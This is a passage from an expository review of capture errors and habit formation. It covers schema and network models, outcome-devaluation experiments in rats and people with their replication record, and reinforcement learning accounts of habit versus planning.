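The disagreement affects how to describe a capture error. In Cooper and Shallice's program, one can look up which schema is in control and which goal it serves. If people work like that, James's diner either had taken up the goal of going to bed or had not. The network has only a pattern of activation that has moved closer to one task than to another, so there may be no definite answer about which goal it had.

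### Predictions beyond the categories

These theories predict what should make a capture error more or less likely, whereas a list of categories can only classify a slip after it has happened. In Norman's theory, a longer delay before the junction should increase the risk, while a clear cue at the junction should reduce it. In the network, the risk should also rise gradually with the relative frequency of the competing routine. Everyday slips and the behaviour of patients are modelled there as the same kind of disturbance at different strengths. Mild noise displaces whole parts of a task, and stronger noise breaks the parts into fragments.

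Schema theories don't predict the content of an individual slip in much detail. Someone in Norman's collection of slips said "You need a pencil to turn that slot" when they meant a coin. Norman admits that his theory explains how someone can say a wrong word but not why the word was "pencil".

The network's most distinctive prediction is that distraction does more harm in the middle of a subtask than just before a choice point, even though the person needs to remember what comes next at the choice point. In the simulation, a burst of noise in the middle of adding cream caused many errors, which appeared only when the network reached the next choice point. The same burst near the end of adding cream caused none. Halfway through adding cream, the next few actions are the same whether or not the sugar is already in the cup, so the hidden patterns for those two situations are very similar and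 noise can easily turn one into the other. By the end, the patterns are more distinct again because the next action depends on whether the sugar has been added.

Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) tested this by frequently interrupting people as they repeatedly made coffee. As predicted, people made more errors after interruptions in the middle of a subtask than after interruptions at its end. Simple decay of an intention would not obviously produce this difference. In the invented fish store figures, a one-minute interruption weakens the detour schema by the same amount whether it comes halfway along the road or just before the junction.

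A supporter of schemas could reasonably reply, however, that someone interrupted between subtasks has to ask what to do next when they return, which brings their attention back at the choice point. Someone interrupted while pouring can carry on pouring and reach the choice point while thinking about something else. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to distract people without stopping them, so that they never had to decide how to resume.

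Several steps before the network added sugar a second time, its hidden pattern had usually come to resemble the one for unsweetened coffee, even though its actions were still correct. If the network models people accurately, a driver going to the fish store could forget the detour a mile before the junction, where both routes still require the same driving.

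## Laboratory tests of whether habits ignore outcomes

In Norman's theory, practice makes a routine easier to set off. Learning theorists go further and claim that enough repetition turns an action into a habit in the strict laboratory sense. If this holds for people, a driver could turn towards home at the junction without wanting to go there even for a moment. The claim is based on experiments on rats. Psychologists first reported the same effect in human volunteers in 2009, and most attempts to repeat that result have failed.

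### Rats and a lever

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets seems to act on purpose. Around 1981, Adams and Dickinson developed the outcome devaluation test to find out whether it does. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a fall in the pellets' value can directly change how often the rat presses only if the rat knows that pressing produces pellets and can judge what they are worth to it now.

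The experimenter trains the rat to press the lever. Back in its home cage, the rat then either eats pellets until it is full or eats some and receives lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. When it returns to the lever, pressing no longer produces anything, and the experimenter counts the presses.

The devaluation happens away from the lever because a rat that felt sick while pressing might learn to avoid the lever. In the home cage, it can learn only that the pellets are bad. To press less afterwards, it has to combine this with its knowledge that the lever produces pellets. The lever delivers no pellets during the test because the rat could otherwise taste one, dislike it and gradually press less, and even a pure habit would weaken in this way. Without pellets, a rat that presses less from the start must be using what it already knew.

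A rat might also press less because it is unwell or has lost its appetite, so experimenters need a comparison with food that has kept its value. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity of Distinct Actions to Reward Devaluation* describes an experiment in which each mouse ate one reward and then received lithium chloride. The next day it ate a different reward and received harmless salt water. The researchers repeated this two-day cycle until the devaluation met a set criterion before running the test.

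Rats press less for food that has lost its value after moderate training, but keep pressing for it after extensive training. The result also depends on how the rats are trained. Habits form faster when a reward becomes available after a certain time than when the rat earns it with a certain number of presses. Rats that learn two responses for two different rewards can remain goal-directed even after long training. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, add that the devaluation test has had replication problems in rodents as well as in people.

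### The slips-of-action task

Experimenters can devalue an outcome for human volunteers just by telling them that it has lost its value, as they do in the slips-of-action task. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (Watson, Gladwin and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which participants learn which key to press for each of several pictures to earn a fruit worth points. For example, a picture of bananas might signal that the right-hand key will earn a coconut. The experimenter then tells participants that some of the fruits they have been earning will now lose them points, and shows the original pictures in quick succession. Participants should press for the fruits that still earn points and do nothing for the others. Pressing for a fruit that now loses points counts as a slip of action.

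The task has a serious flaw. Every fruit earns points during training, so participants can do well by learning to press right for bananas and ignoring the coconut. Someone who has done this won't know what to do about bananas when coconuts lose their value. They will probably press as before, and the experimenter will count the response as habitual even though the participant is still trying to earn points.

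Watson, Gladwin and colleagues designed a version in which people have to learn the outcomes. Vans and scooters carried four kinds of ice cream, and before each block of training participants learned which two kinds would earn them points and which two would lose them points. They could do well only by knowing what each vehicle carried. In the test, participants found it harder to hold back from vehicles they had learned to respond to than from vehicles they had learned to ignore, which shows that old responses interfered with new instructions. Longer training made the responses feel more automatic, but it did not make participants less flexible.

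### Three days of pressing for snacks

Tricomi and colleagues published the first human version of the rat result in 2009. Their volunteers saw abstract patterns on a screen and pressed keys at their own pace to earn M&Ms or Fritos. A reward became available about every ten seconds. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Both groups then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them and returned to the keys for a test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had tired of, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

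Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues ran five experiments of their own on the effect of longer training. The last two were close copies of the 2009 study.

| Experiment | People | How the outcome lost its value | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | Experimenters disconnected the shocks to one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | Experimenters removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
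| Slips-of-action task | 43 | Experimenters announced that some coins now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per picture |
| Copy of the 2009 study in New York | 64 | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more | 1 or 3 days |
| Copy of the 2009 study in Amsterdam | 51 | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more | 1 or 3 days |

None of the five experiments showed that more training made people less sensitive to the outcome. In the shock experiment, participants cut their responses by 74 per cent on the disconnected side and by 2 per cent on the other, and the amount of training made no significant difference. In the noise experiment, the group with an intermediate amount of training differed somewhat from the briefly trained group, but the group with the most training did not. In the New York experiment, the three-day group averaged 8,642 key presses during training and the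 one-day group 1,897, yet devaluation affected both about equally. In each of the last three experiments, the data were roughly four times as likely if longer training had no effect on sensitivity as if it had one.

These failures do not prove that overtraining has no effect. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, so three days may be far too short. The original volunteers also lay in a noisy brain scanner, and stress may encourage habits. But the difference between Tricomi's groups could have come from how well they remembered an instruction. Participants heard on their first day that they did not have to keep pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. The one-day group took the test that same day, while the three-day group took it two days later. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this detail is minor but admit that it could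 explain the result.

### Are people habitual after one day?

Four laboratories, in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv, then repeated the snack experiment with 306 people, following a plan registered in advance. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports no effect of training duration at any site. On average, people pressed less for the snack they had just eaten their fill of, whether they had trained for one day or three.

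They then looked at individuals. For each person they calculated an index of how far devaluation had changed behaviour:

index = (change in pressing for the valued snack) − (change in pressing for the devalued snack)

Suppose someone pressed three times a second for both snacks during training. In the test, they still press three times a second for the valued snack but only once a second for the other. The changes are 0 and −2, so the index is 2. If pressing changes equally for both snacks, the index is zero, which Pool and colleagues take as a sign of habit. A statistical analysis divided the participants into 94 whose behaviour changed and 212 whose behaviour changed little or not at all. The unresponsive participants made up 68 per cent of the one-day group and 71 per cent of the three-day group.

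Pool and colleagues concluded that the task might produce habits too quickly. If most people have already formed a habit by the end of the first day, two more days of training cannot add much. In an exploratory analysis of the 199 people who completed questionnaires, those who reported little anxiety and worry did become less sensitive with more training, while more anxious people were already insensitive after one day. Pool and colleagues suggested that this might explain the original result, because anxious people may be less willing to volunteer for a brain scan.

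In a later experiment, Gera, Bar Or and colleagues ran the task in the scanner again (*Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, 2023). They trained 62 people for three days and 61 for one, and again found no effect of the extra training. They too found that most participants in both groups had barely changed their behaviour and concluded that people form habits quickly in this task.

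*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, in line with De Houwer's objection to devaluation tests: many of the "habitual" participants still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat what they earned during the test, and they may have been collecting snacks for later. Some may have stopped eating early because they were embarrassed or wanted to finish the experiment. Others may have kept pressing out of boredom. Pool and colleagues had checked that people's liking for the snack fell, but the average can fall a long way even if some people's liking hardly changes.

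Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of snacks so that they could make an outcome unwelcome. Participants pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added to their pay. After training, they saw a message saying that one of the two would now reduce their pay. The analysis covered 107 students, of whom 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three.

The length of training again had no significant effect on how much devaluation changed people's pressing. This time the analysis put 71 people in the responsive group and only 36 in the other, and even those 36 mostly pressed less for the picture that now cost them money. The responsive group included 56 per cent of the people with one day of training and 77 per cent of those with three. If longer training produced habits, the percentage should have been lower after three days than after one. Vázquez-Millán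 and colleagues think the longer training made people more familiar with the task and less likely to misunderstand the change.

The people who changed their behaviour least also tended to rate the devalued picture more favourably. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from the four laboratories and the scanner experiment. People whose liking for the snack had fallen less also cut back less on pressing for it.

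These correlations are modest, at 0.32 in the new data and 0.20 and 0.28 in the older sets, so ratings of the outcome leave most of the variation between people unexplained. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues changed the reward and the method of devaluation, and did not run a comparison group with snacks. They predicted a single group of responsive participants but found two. Part of that division came from a fault in the index. Some people pressed so rarely during training that they could stop completely and still have an index near zero, which counted as insensitivity to the outcome.

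On balance, the reply is more convincing than the claim that people form habits in a day. If habits grow with repetition, they should be stronger after three days of training than after one. Pool and colleagues can explain why they found no difference only by supposing that the habit is already near full strength after two short sessions. Their exploratory finding about anxiety was the best evidence that training still mattered for some people, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not replicate it.

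### Overtraining on a telephone

The best evidence on the other side comes from Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*. They suspected that laboratory training was too short, too concentrated and too unlike ordinary life, so they put a game on people's own phones. Participants could open it at any time of day to land a spaceship and dig for gold, which was worth real money. Each visit lasted about ten seconds and cost a little gold. On the third day for one group, and on the tenth for two others, participants saw a message that the warehouse was full. For the rest of that day, any gold they found would be worthless to them, so each further visit would only lose them gold.

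People in all three groups opened the game much less often after the message, but the drop was smaller after longer training. The estimated fall, based on a fitted statistical model, was about 88 per cent in the short-training group and 72 to 77 per cent in the other two. The laboratory studies had failed to find this effect. Participants learned only one routine for one reward, an important similarity to the successful rat experiments.

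The result still needs replication. The statistical model Gera, Barak and Schonberg had planned did not fit the data, and they chose another after comparing three alternatives. A separate preplanned index of how far each person had adapted averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training, which is no real difference. People who played most tended to be more goal-directed, although they had repeated the routine more often. Gera and colleagues think strong motivation may help people stop when playing is no longer worthwhile.

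### Responding on the beat

In the snack and money experiments, participants could take as long as they liked over each press. They might have prepared the old response out of habit every time and then suppressed it before moving. The finished action alone would not reveal this.

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tried to measure responses before people had time to correct them. In their forced-response method, which Rafei and colleagues describe, participants hear four evenly spaced tones and must respond exactly on the fourth. A picture that tells them which response to make appears at an unpredictable moment before that tone. They have plenty of time to prepare if it appears early, but almost none if it appears late. Because the time of the response is fixed, they cannot gain accuracy by waiting.

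Participants first learned which response went with each of four pictures, and some practised for much longer than others. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the pictures, a procedure called response remapping. When participants had little time to prepare, they often made the old response to these pictures, more so after long practice than after short. With more time, they mostly gave the new response, and the effect of practice disappeared.

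The usual explanation is that seeing the picture quickly prepares the old response, while the new instruction takes longer to have an effect. If the tone comes early enough, only the old response is ready. Several laboratories have since found the same dependence on preparation time. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe one such study, in which people with long training also needed more time to produce the new response correctly.

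Remapping and devaluation tests differ in more than time pressure. In remapping tests, people must replace one response with another, whereas in most devaluation tests they must withhold a response. Remapping tests also don't require people to remember what each response earned. Someone might still expect a devaluation test to reveal habits if time pressure were added.

### The same training before both tests

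Rafei and colleagues tested this directly by giving two groups of online volunteers (29 and 28 people) the same six training sessions of 240 trials each. Participants helped a character called Sam contact four organisations, shown as coloured buildings, by choosing either a telephone or a bicycle for each one. The correct choice earned points and a picture of either people or nature, the two things Sam enjoyed.

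The groups differed only in what happened on the test day. One group learned that Sam was bored with either people or nature, and that they should no longer respond to the organisations that led to that outcome. For the other group, two organisations had changed how they wanted Sam to contact them, so participants had to switch between telephone and bicycle. Both groups had to respond on the last of three tones and had 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare.

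Rafei and colleagues counted the old responses that were now wrong. They also calculated an index that corrects for how readily people responded when the trained response was still right:

index = 1 − (trained responses when still right − old responses when now wrong)

Both terms are proportions of trials. A person who follows the new instructions perfectly scores 0, and a person who ignores them and responds as before scores 1.

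| Time to prepare | Old responses in remapping, change from shortest time | Old responses in devaluation, change from shortest time | Remapping index | Devaluation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 seconds | – | – | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.5–0.8 seconds | −19 percentage points | +4 percentage points | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.8–1.1 seconds | −27 percentage points | +7 percentage points | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1.1–1.4 seconds | −28 percentage points | +6 percentage points | 0.10 | 0.32 |

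In the remapping test, both measures fell steeply as people had more time, as the race explanation predicts. In the devaluation test, the raw count of old responses rose with more time, while the corrected index fell slightly. Two participants who did the opposite of what they were told accounted for much of the rise in the raw count. Without them, only the increase at 0.8 to 1.1 seconds remained significant.

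The two measures disagree because people with very little time often failed to respond when they should have. In the shortest window of the devaluation test, they responded on about 79 per cent of trials where the outcome was still wanted and about 17 per cent of trials where it was not, which gives an index of roughly 1 − (0.79 − 0.17) = 0.38. In the longest window, the response rates were about 84 per cent and 17 per cent.

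Rafei and colleagues reason that a general reluctance to respond had hidden some habitual slips at the shortest times, and that the index reveals them. This is plausible if the reluctance affected both kinds of trial equally. But the index fell because people responded more often for outcomes they wanted, not because they got better at withholding responses for the unwanted one, so even the corrected figures are weak evidence that extra time helped people overcome a habit.

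Some of the apparent slips may have come from forgetting. In the devaluation group, knowledge of which outcome went with which building fell from 93 per cent correct in the first session to 79 per cent on the test day. People who knew less tended to score higher on the index, even though the experimenters had corrected participants' errors just before the test. Rafei and colleagues also did not check whether participants had stopped valuing the outcome.

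The remapping experiment allowed only two responses, so a random error on a changed building would look exactly like a return to the old response. It also cannot show that practice caused the errors, because everyone had the same amount of training. That evidence has to come from Hardwick and colleagues, who compared different amounts of practice.

### What the old response can do

Remapping experiments give good evidence that a practised response can override a newer instruction when people must act quickly. They do not show that people have stopped caring about the outcome, because its value never changes during the experiment. Someone who presses the old key may still be trying to earn the reward but relying, in the rush, on an outdated belief about which key produces it. Buabang and colleagues have proposed this kind of explanation for slips under time pressure.

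Luque and colleagues came closer to linking practice with outcomes. They asked people to make a different response when an outcome had lost its value, and measured how long correct responses took. The devaluation slowed people more after longer training, but only under time pressure. This suggests that practice had strengthened the old response, although participants still overcame it. Martínez-López and colleagues later gave one group of people both this test and a remapping test. Those who slowed down most on Luque's test did not make more old responses on the remapping test, so the two measures may reflect different effects of practice.

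People may also persist in a devaluation test because their control over a habit is weak, even if the habit is no stronger than usual. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, often keep responding for devalued outcomes. In one study that de Wit and colleagues discuss, the patients' errors on the slips-of-action task were related to how well they knew what each response earned, but not to how well they knew which response went with each picture. De Wit and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker goal-directed control, which could explain the errors without unusually strong habits.

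Habits built up over years may behave differently from those that a laboratory can train in a week. Du and Haith found that long practice made a response harder to withhold only when it relied on associations learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. In a field experiment, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more there than people with weak habits, even when the popcorn was stale, but this difference did not appear in a meeting room. This looks much more like indifference to the outcome than the results of the snack experiments do. However, the researchers did not create the popcorn habit, so people with strong and weak habits may have differed in other ways.

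Experimenters have yet to show reliably that overtraining makes a healthy volunteer's response insensitive to its outcome. The telephone game is the most promising attempt. Remapping produces errors much more like everyday capture errors, but its participants return to the old response because they have less than half a second to prepare, while a driver who misses the turn for the fish store has usually had several minutes.

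## Reinforcement learning models of habit and planning

Perhaps a driver who misses the turn for the fish store never weighs the choice, because repeating what has worked before takes less effort than working out what is best today. Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how agents learn from reward which actions to choose, lets researchers state this idea precisely and calculate when relying on habit should lead to an error.

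### Stored values and predicted outcomes

In model-free control, the agent stores a single number for each action in each situation. This number, Q, is an estimate of how much reward the action brings. After each attempt the agent updates it:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far one experience moves the estimate. For a rat that has never pressed a lever, Q starts at 0. If a food pellet is worth 1 and α is 0.1, the first pellet raises Q to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. After thirty pellets, Q is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 0.96.

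In model-based control, the agent remembers what each action leads to and calculates its value only when it has to choose:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its current worth)

If every press produces a pellet worth 1, the value of pressing is 1. Suppose the rat then eats pellets in its home cage and becomes sick, so that a pellet is now worth 0. The model-based value of pressing drops to 0 at once. Q is still 0.96, because the rule changes it only after a press and the rat has not pressed since. When the rat returns to a lever that no longer delivers pellets, each press lowers Q by a tenth of its current value, so Q falls below half its former value after seven presses.

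Even after only five pellets, when Q is 0.41, making the rat sick does not change Q. A rat with only model-free control would therefore ignore devaluation after any amount of training, while one with only model-based control would always respond to it. To explain why rats' response to devaluation changes with training, a theory needs both kinds of control and a rule for when each takes over.

### When to plan and when to rely on memory

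*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain relies on habit or planning according to which gives the more certain estimate of an action's value. Experiments on brain damage in rats had already suggested that habit and planning can each substitute for the other. After damage to the outer part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, rats remain sensitive to devaluation of the reward even when overtrained. After damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, they are insensitive to it even with moderate training.

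Early in training, the model-based estimate is more certain because it makes fuller use of each experience. The rat has to press the lever and then go to the food tray. After one success, a planning rat can connect the lever with the food. Stored values spread backwards only one step at a time, because the value of pressing is updated from the current stored value of going to the tray. With the learning rate used above, the first pellet raises the value of going to the tray to 0.1 and leaves the value of pressing at 0. The second pellet raises the value of pressing to only 0.01.

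After long training, stored values can become more reliable than planning. Planning adds some error with each step the animal looks ahead, because it cannot follow every branch, whereas looking up a stored value adds none. Daw and colleagues also assumed that the task might change at any time, so neither estimate ever becomes perfectly certain. In their simulations, stored values controlled lever pressing after long training, but planning still controlled going to the food tray, which is one step closer to the food. Planning also kept control of lever pressing when the animal had two actions for two different foods, because it then had less recent experience of each. Rats show the same pattern, though the evidence about the food tray is thinner, and the model's designers already knew these results when they built it.

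Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that an animal in this model never stops planning, even when stored values determine what it does. Practice should then make its choices no faster. Yet rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look each way before choosing, and they do this much less after long training. In the alternative model, the animal plans only when the expected benefit is greater than the cost in time:

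plan if VPI > R̄ × τ

R̄ is the average reward per second and τ is the time that planning takes, so their product is the reward the animal gives up while it plans. VPI, the value of perfect information, is the average gain the animal can expect from learning an action's true value. Learning the true value helps only if it changes the animal's choice, which could easily happen while the stored values of two actions are uncertain and close together. Once one action is clearly better, VPI falls towards zero.

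Keramati and colleagues simulated rats given 40 or 240 training trials. After 40 trials, planning was still worth the time, and lever pressing fell as soon as the food lost its value. In the longer simulation, planning had stopped after almost 100 trials, so pressing continued after devaluation. But the test delivered no food, so the average reward gradually fell and the simulated rat gave up less reward by taking time to plan. The stored values of the two actions also moved closer together, and eventually the rat began to plan again. A real overtrained rat should therefore keep pressing at first, then slow down to plan, and then change its behavior.

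The two models make different predictions about some choices after long training:

| Choice after long training | Uncertainty model | Time-cost model |
|---|---|---|
| One rewarded action | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions available together, same outcome | Habit or planning | Planning |
| Two actions available together, different outcomes of equal worth | Planning | Planning |
| Two actions available together, different outcomes of clearly unequal worth | Planning | Habit |

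When Keramati and colleagues made this comparison, experimenters had tested only the first and third situations, where the models agree. The drive home is most like the last situation. On an ordinary day, going straight on at the junction is clearly better than turning off, so the time-cost model predicts a habit and the uncertainty model does not.

The time-cost model also gives the more direct prediction about hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that VPI is 0.05 and planning takes half a second. If the average reward is 0.04 per second, planning forgoes 0.02 in reward and is worth doing. If the average reward is 0.20 per second, planning forgoes 0.10 and the animal should rely on habit. A deadline shorter than τ would rule out planning. The uncertainty model does not represent time, so it needs the extra assumption that hurried planning is cut short and becomes less accurate. With that assumption,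 both models predict that people in a hurry return to practised responses, as they do in remapping experiments. Neither model easily explains why extra time made so little difference in Rafei and colleagues' devaluation test.

The human evidence on overtraining is also weak. Both models were designed to explain its effects, but experimenters have mostly failed to reproduce them in volunteers. The general idea that people adjust how much they plan has better support. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether people can learn to do this and concluded that the demands of the environment guide the balance between habit and planning. Motivation may matter as well. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (2026) reports a simulation of a task in which a habit conflicts with an instruction. Strong habits produced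 fast, wrong answers when motivation was low, but did little harm when it was high.

Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their rule that also describes capture errors fairly well. The rule calculates the benefit of planning from stored values alone. Telling a person that circumstances have changed alters what the person knows but not the stored values, so the rule gives no reason to start planning. Suppose a driver has promised to bring home fish. After hundreds of drives, the stored value of going straight on is high and certain, so the model predicts that the driver will go home without planning. It predicts this for nearly every such trip, but real drivers often remember the fish. Neither model includes an intention that can be active on one day and fade on another.

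### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, looked for both kinds of control without devaluing any outcome. Seventeen people each made about 200 pairs of choices. In each pair, they first chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other character's screen. Each screen offered two more options, each with some chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

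The most informative trials are those in which someone wins after a rare transition. Suppose character A usually leads to a pink screen and B to a blue one, and everything has a value of 0.50 so far. Someone chooses A, lands on blue and wins. With a learning rate of 0.1, a model-free learner who credits the win to the first choice raises A to 0.55. B stays at 0.50, so this learner becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner raises the value of the winning option on the blue screen to 0.55 and then works out what each character is worth:

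A = 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.515

B = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.535

For this learner, B is now the better choice because it usually leads to the blue screen. A person using model-free control therefore tends to repeat the first choice after any win. Under model-based control, a win makes repeating that choice more likely if the transition was common, but less likely if it was rare.

Daw and colleagues found both signs in the group as a whole. The plain effect of reward was clear in 14 of the 17 people and the reversal in 10, with 7 showing both. In a fitted model that mixed the two kinds of value, the median weight was 61 per cent for model-free values and 39 per cent for model-based ones. Brain scans showed that a signal in the lower part of the striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free learning, reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched people's choices.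 This result is hard to reconcile with theories that propose two cleanly separate controllers.

Many later studies have found the same mixture. A 2025 study of people with alcohol problems, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, found an average balance of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the same choices can also come from planning with a wrong model of the task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that many people plan this way. For example, someone may think that A now leads to blue because it did last time. After winning on blue, this person plans to return there and chooses A again. An analysis that assumes everyone understands the task would count the choice as model-free.

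The two researchers had not set out to show this. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, their account of the work, describes results in which reward sometimes had a negative effect that neither kind of learning could explain. They decided that participants had misunderstood the task, and replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave physical causes for what happened. With the story, the evidence for model-free learning disappeared. An earlier paper by the same pair, *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), had shown that the opposite confusion is also possible, because in some versions of the task a purely model-free learner produces the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

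Other researchers later gave the same story to 59 students and again found a mixture of model-based and model-free behaviour. The mixture remained when they excluded students who had failed a test of their understanding. This reply weakens the claim that good instructions remove all model-free behaviour, but a short questionnaire cannot detect every mistaken belief about the task. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Explicit knowledge of task structure* that such knowledge is the main determinant of whether people act in a model-based way.

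Even real model-free learning in the two-step task might not be habit. A habit should grow with practice, but Economides and colleagues found in 2015 that extended training made people more model-based. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* reports that people who planned more in the two-step task also did better on the slips-of-action task, while their degree of model-free control showed no such relationship. The two-step task therefore seems to measure planning reasonably well, but is a poor guide to how easily a routine will take over.

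### Repetition without reward

A stored value still depends on reward, so it is an odd basis for habits that people keep up when they gain nothing from them. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, a 2024 report of experiments that varied how often people performed a response, argues that model-free learning fails to capture this independence from outcomes. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues also want to separate habits from model-free learning.

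Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits contain no values. On this view, repeating an action makes a person more likely to do it again, whether or not it was rewarded, as The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explains. According to Shenhav, learning that an outcome had become worthless should be enough to change a habit if habits depended on value, but if they depend on repetition, people have to relearn the behaviour itself.

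A simple way to write this is to give each action a habit strength H:

H ← H + α(c − H)

Here c is 1 if the agent has just performed the action and 0 if it did something else in the same situation. With a learning rate of 0.1, thirty presses bring H to 0.96, the same value Q reached after thirty pellets. When the pellets stop, seven more presses lower Q to 0.46 but raise H to 0.98.

There is some sign of such an effect in people. In the original two-step experiment, participants tended to repeat their first choice regardless of reward. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) describes a model that includes a tendency to repeat actions regardless of their value. In this model, goal-directed control had less influence as people repeated their behaviour. This account is attractive as an explanation of capture errors because the most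 frequent routine wins simply because it is frequent, as Reason's principle requires.

Repetition alone cannot fully explain behavior, since an action that strengthened itself every time would never stop. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) notes that overtrained animals ignore devaluation only in tests where the outcome does not appear. When pressing the lever does produce the unwanted food, something evidently overrides the habit. A value-free theory therefore needs a goal-directed controller and a rule for sharing control with it.

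### Sequences that run as a unit

Dezfouli and Balleine (2012), in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, raise a different objection to stored values. They trained 32 rats to press a lever for sugar solution, half of them for 120 rewards and half for 360. Later the sugar arrived every ten seconds without a press, but for some rats each press delayed it by another ten seconds. The moderately trained rats learned to press less, but the overtrained rats pressed as much as comparison rats whose presses had no effect.

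A rat that relied on stored values should have changed its behavior quickly. If pressing is now worth 0 and waiting is worth 1, and their stored values start at 0.96 and 0, then with the same learning rate as before, seven experiences of each lower the value of pressing to 0.46 and raise the value of waiting to 0.52. The theory could still hold if long, stable training slows further learning. Dezfouli and Balleine reply that slow learning cannot also explain the devaluation test, in which the rat receives no new information about the outcome to learn from. This reply is not decisive, because a theory could explain the devaluation test with stored values and the other test with slow learning. Dezfouli and Balleine accept that some variant might explain both.

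They suggest that practice joins separate actions into a chunk. At first the animal checks the situation after each action before choosing the next. Later it may choose the whole sequence at once and run through it without checking. This is faster, but the animal loses reward whenever the next action in the chunk is not the best one. Suppose a light or a tone follows the first action equally often. The usual second action is best after the light, but after the tone it earns one drop of juice when another action would have earned two. The average loss is half a drop, so the chunk is worthwhile if the animal can earn more than that in the time it saves.

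By the same reasoning, the commuter who needs to stop at a shop on 10 of 200 drives home can make errors while following a sensible policy. If a missed stop loses 4 units of reward, always driving straight home loses an average of 0.2 units per drive. If not having to think at the junction saves 0.3 units per drive, the chunk is worth having even though it fails on every shopping day. Dezfouli and Balleine add that the animal does not evaluate the steps inside a chunk while carrying it out, so it may keep using a poor sequence for a long time.

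Some errors in animal experiments look very much like capture errors. Matsumoto and colleagues taught a monkey to push three buttons in a fixed order as each lit up. When they moved the third light, the monkey still pushed the old third button on the first trial and sometimes on the second. Desmurget and Turner found that when a random series began like a practised one, the animal responded as if the practised series would continue. Norman reports a similar error by a person who was counting at a copying machine and, after reaching ten, continued with "Jack, Queen, King".

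Chunks can also produce behaviour that looks model-free in the two-step task. Someone who wins after choosing "left, then right" may repeat the pair as a unit, and so repeat the first choice even if the transition was rare. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) tested the two explanations with a modified task and found evidence that people repeated whole sequences but also used model-free control of single actions, which the chunking theory was meant to make unnecessary.

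In newer experiments, people practise a sequence of key presses and then make choices that agree or conflict with it. In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023), people had 0.6 seconds for each choice. The practised sequence influenced them when it agreed or conflicted with the goal, but had little or no effect when two responses were equally good or equally bad. This is surprising because a habit that added a constant push towards one response should matter most when the person has no other reason to choose. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, applied computational models to a similar conflict in 60 people and also describe a context-dependent interaction. A model of capture errors may therefore need to include what people expect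 a practised sequence to be useful for, as well as how often they have performed it.

### A whole routine at the wrong time

Chunking is the most natural of these explanations for why an intruding routine runs intact. Stored values and repetition strengths select one response at a time, but they can still produce a long routine if each step leads to a situation that prompts the next, much as in James's chain of movements. For example, once a driver has missed the turn-off, everything in view belongs to the road home. But when someone counting pages at a copying machine continues past ten with "jack, queen", nothing in view prompts those words, so the next item has to come from the sequence itself.

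The chunking theory, at least in its strict form, explains driving less well. A driver can't get home by performing a fixed series of movements, because they have to stop for red lights and other cars. The chunk would have to be a series of route choices, with the driver's hands and feet still responding to the road. Dezfouli and Balleine's examples are mostly button presses and turns in a maze, where the movements can be fixed in advance.

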